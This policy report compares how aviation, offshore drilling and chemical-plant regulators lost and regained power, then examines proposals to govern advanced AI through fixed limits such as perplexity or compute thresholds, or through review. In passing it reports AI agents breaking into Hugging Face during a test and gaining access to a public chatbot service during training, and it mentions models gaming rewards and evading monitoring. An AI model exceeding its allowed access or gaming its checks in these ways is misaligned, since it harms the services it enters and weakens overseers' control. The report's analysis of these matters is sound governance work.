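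Heavy delegation was also normal at companies whose new planes did not crash. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The share of work that the FAA delegated therefore cannot explain the MAX crashes by itself. The kind of work matters more, and for the MAX the agency delegated analyses of a new and dangerous function that it had originally decided to check itself.

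Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. It may not delegate the safety assessment of a critical system until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information. The FAA had already kept the checks on the redesigned MAX for itself before it let the plane fly again in November 2020, according to HSToday. But staff of the Republican-controlled Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had still improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times.

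The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations but gave itself until the end of 2025 to carry out some of them, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The inspector general's office lists two as still open. One concerns the rule on adding new technology to an old design, as Boeing did with the MAX.

### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

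The FAA had also taken back from Boeing the job of certifying that each finished plane is safe to fly. It did so for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, after manufacturing defects. In August 2023 officials tried to return this job to Boeing. The inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria, that inspections were finding more problems with the 737, and that they had based their case for the 787 on three inspections.

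On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing's workers had not refitted the four bolts that held it. Nobody died, but the accident stopped the plan to let Boeing certify new MAXs itself again. It also suggests that FAA certification is not enough, because the agency's own inspectors had been certifying every new MAX for four years. A final inspection is unlikely to reveal missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

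From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months the results were similar, and the FAA announced that Boeing would certify all its new MAX and 787 planes from July 20 (FAA, 2026). The decision does well on the earlier question about evidence, because the trial could have gone against Boeing. But the results would also have been similar if both sets of inspectors were missing the same faults. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing, when someone could have noticed the missing bolts. Boeing still cannot approve its own designs for the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

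### Offshore drilling: one agency for revenue and safety

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and regulated the companies' safety. Unlike Japan's old nuclear regulator, which only shared a ministry with the industry's promoters, the MMS did both jobs itself. President Obama's commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded in its January 2011 report, *Deep Water*, that revenue had come before safety at the agency.

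The agency lost much of its power through drift. Its budget reached its lowest point in 1996, just as companies were moving into much deeper and more dangerous water. In the Gulf of Mexico it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities. In 1991 it proposed that every operator should have a safety management plan. The industry objected, and its trade body, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote a recommended practice, which the MMS left voluntary. The agency proposed a compulsory version in 2009 that included only four parts of the industry's document, and had not finished it by the spring of 2010.

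The agency also did little environmental review. It excluded most exploration plans in the central and western Gulf from detailed study, assuming they would do little harm. In 2009 it excluded BP's plan for the Macondo well. (The DOE used the same kind of exclusion for advanced reactors in 2026.) Even without the exclusions, staff would have struggled to study a plan properly, because the law gave the agency only 30 days to decide on one.

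Anyone could look up the agency's duties, the exclusions and the unfinished rule, but the quality of individual reviews was much harder to see. The MMS had approved a BP spill plan for the Gulf that listed walruses among the local wildlife. Four days before the blowout, BP asked permission to set a cement plug much deeper than usual, and an MMS official agreed in about 90 minutes. The agency's rules did not require the pressure test used to check whether the well was sealed, or explain how to do one.

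On April 20, 2010, the crew misread that test. The well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 workers. Oil flowed for 87 days, and government scientists estimated that nearly 5 million barrels escaped. The commission traced most of the mistakes to poor management at BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. A better regulator might not have prevented those mistakes, but it could have required a standard procedure for the test.

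The interior secretary broke up the MMS within weeks, and by October 2011 three separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety. He did this by order, so a later secretary could reunite them without asking Congress. The department made safety management plans compulsory in October 2010. Rules on controlling wells then changed with each administration:

| Year | President | Change to the well-control rules |
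|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Obama | Stricter standards for blowout preventers, the valves that should seal a well in an emergency, and checks by organisations that the safety bureau had approved |
| 2019 | Trump | Revision of 68 of the rule's 342 provisions, by the bureau's count; the outside checkers no longer needed its approval |
| 2023 | Biden | Outside checkers needed accreditation, and companies had to send the bureau their data on equipment failures |

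All three changes went through notice and comment, and the public could read the reasons for them. They may be typical of erosion that happens in the open, because opponents can see what they have lost and campaign to get it back.

### Chemical plants: a law that ran out

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress worried that terrorists might blow up a chemical plant or steal its chemicals. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, in force from 2007, required sites to report if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security ranked the sites by risk. Those with the highest risk, about 3,200 by 2023, had to get a security plan approved and admit inspectors. The standards set goals, such as preventing theft, and let each company choose its methods.

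Congress authorised the programme only for limited periods, and the last one ended on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. In the Senate, a quick vote needed the consent of every member, and Senator Rand Paul, the co-sponsor of the bill for a pathogen research board, objected. He doubted that the programme was effective and suspected that it duplicated others.

The inspectors could no longer require a company to let them in or make it fix a weakness. Sites no longer had to report new chemicals, so the government gradually lost track of where the dangerous stocks were. Companies also lost the service that checked their staff against the terrorist watchlist, to which they had been submitting about 9,000 new names a month. They could still ask for advice, but they did not have to follow it.

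The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, estimated that it would have carried out about 160 inspections a month, and that more than a third of past inspections had found a security gap. At those rates, the agency missed about 1,900 inspections in the first year without the programme, at least 640 of which would have found a gap.

The expiry date was in the law, and both the agency and the industry's main trade body, the American Chemistry Council, asked Congress to renew the programme. It lapsed because one senator objected and the legislative calendar was full. Regulatory capture does not explain the lapse, since the companies wanted to keep their regulator. Nobody has traced an attack to the lapse, but attacks on chemical plants are so rare that this is weak evidence that the programme was unnecessary. Congress had still not restored it by the second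 anniversary of the lapse, in July 2025.

### The board that investigates chemical accidents

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which Congress created in 1990, looks for the causes of chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. According to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), it has fewer than 50 employees and has made more than 1,000 recommendations. The White House wants to close it, arguing that it repeats work by the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, says those agencies mainly check whether a company broke an existing rule, while the board can find causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance.

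President Trump has repeatedly proposed cutting the Chemical Safety Board's budget to zero. Congress has refused each time, but the board has still weakened. Its budget has been $14.4 million since 2023, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster*. Three years of 3% inflation would have cut the value of that budget by about 8%. In June 2026, three of the board's five seats were vacant.

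On May 26, 2026, a tank of hot caustic liquid failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 workers. Congress was then considering cutting the Chemical Safety Board's budget to about $8.2 million. In June, while investigators were at the mill, a House committee instead approved $14 million for 2027, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The full House, the Senate and the president still had to approve that amount.

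The board was still working in November. In August it had reported that an inspection of the Longview tank found serious thinning of its wall months before the tank failed. The board's influence depends on whether others act on its recommendations. The American Petroleum Institute strengthened its guidance on emergency valves in May 2026, after the board recommended it, but the EPA and OSHA have not acted on similar recommendations from 2024, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Video Highlights Need for Remote Isolation at Chemical Facilities*. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* reports that an Ohio company where an explosion killed a worker in 2021 has not replied to the board's letters about five recommendations.

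### What people could see, and what brought the powers back

| | Aviation | Offshore drilling | Chemical plant security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the power went | Delegation | Conflicting duties, and drift | Expiry |
| Visible to anyone who looked | The 2005 rule and the auditors' warnings | The agency's two roles, the exclusions and the unfinished rule | The date in the law and the House vote |
| Hidden from outsiders | Which MAX tasks the FAA had handed over | How little time staff spent on a permit | Which sites have stopped following their security plans |
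| Who could restore it | The FAA, then Congress | The interior secretary | Only Congress |

Delegation was the hardest loss of power to see, because the FAA kept its formal authority while other people did more and more of the work. The end of the chemical programme was the easiest to see, but that programme stayed closed, whereas the FAA and the Interior Department tightened their oversight after people had died. Disasters seem to have done more than visibility to restore lost powers. The chemical accident board's budget also looked safer after the Longview disaster than before it.

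### The bias in learning from disasters

Cases that become known through disasters are a biased sample. An inquiry starts with a disaster and looks back for weaknesses, and it would find some in almost any agency. Suppose that 80 of 100 regulators have lost some power over twenty years, and that these losses have no effect on safety. About eight out of ten disasters would still happen under a regulator that had lost power, and each inquiry might blame the loss. To find out whether the loss mattered, investigators would have to compare these regulators with those that had no disaster. The House committee noted that it had examined the delegation programme only at Boeing.

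The *Deep Water* commission found that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain and Norway had by then separated safety regulation from the promotion of oil, though Britain did so only after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The comparison supports the idea that the regulator matters, but working conditions and reporting may also differ.

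Randomly assigned inspections provide stronger evidence. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. These were ordinary injuries, but the result suggests that cutting inspections does harm even where no disaster draws attention to it.

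*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares American reactors that were sold to companies selling power on competitive markets with those that stayed under price regulation. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold, and by some measures it improved. Financial pressure therefore does not always make a plant less safe. However, the NRC oversaw both groups, so the study cannot show what would happen under a weaker regulator.

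Cases in which regulators held firm are hard to study because they leave little evidence. Frances Kelsey of the FDA, who withheld approval of the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s, is famous because the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it. The NRC's enforcement of flood protection at Fort Calhoun attracted notice because the river rose a year later. When an agency refuses a dangerous proposal and nobody tries it elsewhere, there is no inquiry, and the applicant can keep complaining that the refusal was needless.

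## Should advanced AI be governed by fixed limits or by review?

Advanced AI has no equivalent of the NRC. In most countries no agency can refuse permission for a new model, so the debate over fixed limits and review is mainly about rules governments might write and promises companies have made. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have recently proposed both fixed limits and review.

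### Proposals for fixed limits

In September 2025 a group of scientists, former politicians and campaigners issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions that outsiders could verify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the dangers the campaign found agreement on: mass manipulation, harm to children, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The campaigners also want independent testing before release and an international body to audit developers, so their bans would need reviewers too. By early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement.

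In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories would lift the ban only after "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The proposal resembles the temporary ban Sunstein describes, but it could last indefinitely if safety researchers need to study very capable models to reach that consensus.

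The European Union already bans some uses of AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act has forbidden, among other things, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and the use of biometric data to infer people's political opinions. Some bans have exceptions. For instance, police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a missing person if a court or independent authority approves. These bans mainly protect privacy and other fundamental rights, and none is aimed at preventing a catastrophe.

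### Proposals for review

The same Act relies on review for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, lending and education. Before selling a system, the developer must manage its risks, document it and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. In most of these areas the developer does this assessment itself. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which can impose fines.

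On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed principles for a stricter US law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Independent experts would work inside each company with the same access as its staff. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the testers could block training. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. This waiting period would be a fixed rule in a system that otherwise depends on review.

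Companies also review themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Each company writes its own framework, judges whether it has complied and can amend the text.

All these reviews need a way to estimate risk, and there is no agreed method. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Nuclear engineers can break a possible accident into component failures and estimate the probability of each. This approach requires a list of the ways a system might fail, which is hard to produce for a general-purpose model because it works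 in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the failure. Reviewers without a tested method may well miss many dangerous projects, and the earlier formula favours a ban when they do.

### What should a limit forbid?

A ban also needs a definition that people can apply. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions by whether they target a harmful outcome, a use or a capability. Most current proposals add a fourth kind, which uses something measurable as a proxy for danger.

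| What the ban targets | Example | When someone can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | AI must not cause a deadly epidemic | After the harm | It comes too late for a catastrophe |
| A use | Nobody may use AI to plan a gas attack | When someone tries it | The capability is still there for people who ignore the law |
| A capability | No model may be able to design a new virus | Once testers can examine the model | It depends on how good the tests are |
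| A proxy | No training run above a set amount of computing | Before or during training | It can miss dangerous models and stop harmless ones |

Computing power is the usual proxy. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, ten times the EU's figure. On December 4, 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year fell below California's line, including some that had advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from a Chinese technology news site, reports his explanation that better algorithms had produced much of the recent progress. He said the threshold had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. (In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,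 during a test.)

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects this lower threshold to affect his company more than most, because he thinks its training is more efficient. But if algorithms keep improving, developers will eventually build dangerous models below this threshold too. A legislature would have to keep lowering it to prevent this drift.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

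On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different proxy in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers start by training a model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage is called pretraining. Then they use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach the model to reason, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data. If it gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

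log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower score is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. (This is a geometric average and assumes natural logarithms, as is usual.) GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), a later model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%.

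Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress might then outpace work on safety, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They accept that interpreting the standards will require "some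 degree of judgment".

The proposal therefore combines the two approaches. The developer must stop at a fixed number, and a review in which it bears the burden of proof determines when it may continue. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Diario TI reports that Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the limits. The proposal relies on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law.

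Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This is the best reason for stopping at a fixed score, because reviewers cannot examine abilities that don't exist yet. Critics can also use it to object to any particular score.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own pretraining results and offered to work on shared measures. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. He compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's version of an index of model ability from the research group Epoch AI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

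| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive Claude models had almost identical perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Mowshowitz's essay on the proposal, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from the later stages of training.

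Kaplan also expects developers to game the limit once they have to meet it. A company could stop pretraining just short of it and put the rest of its effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks that would be worse for safety, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. On Anthropic's automated tests, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the size of the pretrained model grew. This is weak evidence for his view, since it comes from four models that may differ in other ways, and Kaplan warns that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison.

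The score is also hard to compare between companies because it depends on the test text and on how each developer divides words into tokens. Pachocki had acknowledged this, and also that the score misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI measures the score on its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify the results (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

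Kaplan would use several measures together: tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors based inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. These would describe the danger more accurately than perplexity does. But most of them apply only once a model exists, when its developer may already be able to use it. A developer can track perplexity during pretraining and stop. Kaplan agrees that it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Perplexity may therefore be more useful for deciding when a review must start than for deciding what developers may build.

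The two companies are closer to agreement than their essays suggest, because Pachocki also wants "other measurements" and Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. The companies disagree more about whether the limits should be enforced by the companies themselves or by law.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to interviews about AI automating AI research, and 25 accepted. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

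The interviewees were split on red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments when someone crosses them. This definition covers more than bans. One former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed limit applies regardless of whether a particular model is safe, but it also leaves no room to argue for an exception. That helps only if someone enforces the limit, and another researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following such rules.

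A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that originally worried people. For example, anyone with the model and the test text can calculate perplexity, yet it ranks GPT-4.5 above o3. A vague limit such as "No AI may improve itself" might cover ordinary software that makes AI programs run faster. Researchers also disagreed about timing. One warned that early limits could block useful work and late ones would be useless. A researcher at a frontier company expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

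Almost all of the researchers supported transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Transparency would help regulators see where to set a limit, but would not by itself restrict what companies do. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep for internal use any models that could speed up AI research, and only a fifth expected public release. (The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.) If those who expected internal use are right, a law that requires approval only before release would not cover the models that worry these researchers most.

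Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, only about one in seven invitees took part, and they used an AI model to categorize some of the answers. The split on red lines therefore shows which arguments informed people find persuasive, but not how common each view is. The interviews also took place a year before the frontier developers began proposing limits on themselves.

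### What twenty jurisdictions have forbidden

Schwab and colleagues searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills up to July 30, 2026, in 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and Japan. They recorded each relevant provision from the original text, with some help from AI, and asked local experts to check the results. They also noted where a jurisdiction had no rule.

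Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 targeted a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none with offensive cyberattacks, although both are central to the Global Call. None took effect at a set capability threshold. Several provisions covered loss of control, but they shared no threshold or trigger. India's guidelines, for example, call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, while guidance in New South Wales covers limits on self-replication and a switch to shut a system down.

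The prohibitions also had weak provisions for detecting breaches, and 56% mentioned none. Of the rest, more than half left the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14%, about eight of the 127 prohibitions, named anyone else. Absolute bans were the worst, with 27 of 39 naming no method of detection. Many of these are in criminal laws or ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, so often nobody has the job of looking for breaches. Conditional bans tend to belong to systems that already have supervisors.

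Review looked no stronger. The researchers counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI systems, and only six were binding. Four of the six required someone to carry out an evaluation, and two of those, in EU and South Korean law, applied to the company that had built the model. (The paper's abstract counts only the EU provision.) Ninety of the 136 relied on self-assessment. Eleven jurisdictions had a body for evaluating AI, but only the European AI Office could act on what it found. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot make them change anything.

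The totals count guidance and unpassed bills alongside laws, and the study leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have rules on weapons and cyberattacks. Ordinary criminal law also applies to someone who uses AI to make a nerve agent. The gap is in rules for the companies that build the models. The evidence is fairly clear that, for these companies, neither fixed limits nor review has much enforcement behind it outside the EU.

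### Commitments that became weaker

In September 2023, Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In the third version, published in February 2026, the company no longer promised to do this alone. That version separated the steps Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on risk.

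Anthropic announced the change on its website and explained it in an interview with *Time* magazine. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests of dangerous abilities were harder to interpret than it had hoped. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told the magazine that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm.

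Anthropic made the change publicly, but its reasons were weak by the earlier criteria for erosion. Ambiguous test results do not show that models have become safer, and pressure from competitors was foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic could reply that a promise it no longer intended to keep protected nobody, and that admitting this was more honest than quietly breaking the promise.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. A trial version from December 2023 ruled out releasing any model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards. The April 2025 revision lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic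 risk and said its other policies would deal with it.

Both versions of the framework were public, but few people compared them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new version no longer generally required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI had left this change off its list, and Adler accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments.

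Both companies' reasons depend on how much ground a cautious developer loses to its rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held back their new models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the American lead might largely survive. This weakens the argument that the United States would lose too much by slowing down, but the estimate assumes that American companies slow down together. It is little help in judging what would happen if one company paused while its American rivals carried on.

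The EU has delayed its reviews by amending the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package to simplify digital rules, which included postponing the main duties for high-risk AI that were due to apply in August 2026. The law adopted in 2026 moved them to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission said that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities they needed. Digital rights groups called the wider package a rollback of fundamental rights.

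The reasons for postponing the reviews are plausible, because a company cannot easily assess itself against an unfinished standard. But the EU kept the bans, and the same amending law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. This fits the earlier argument that review is easier to weaken. Review needs standards and trained assessors before it can start, which gives opponents more chances to ask for delay.

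### Commitments that became stricter

OpenAI tightened its practice in 2026. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and from September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. By November it also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release, with a written argument for why the model was safe enough.

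Altman and Brockman describe the September pause as safety and security work done "at a real competitive cost", and mention it to explain why they want shared standards. They do not mention the security incidents that InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links to the pause. In one of these, an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. The incidents showed that the company's controls were inadequate, and it responded by pausing. This supports case-by-case judgement, because no fixed limit on perplexity or computing power would have required a pause for that reason.

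Anthropic also slowed down, nine months after dropping its promise to slow down alone. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment with human values. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were moving too. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

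Some of the pressure for limits comes from the companies' own staff. More than 1,300 employees across all US frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that policymakers should prepare to slow AI down without yet deciding to do it. They think the right preparation would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

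Voluntary restraint is hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the company decides what qualifies. But Anthropic had already reported the delay in the risk disclosures it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, the writer believes Anthropic did postpone something, though only the company can confirm the dates.
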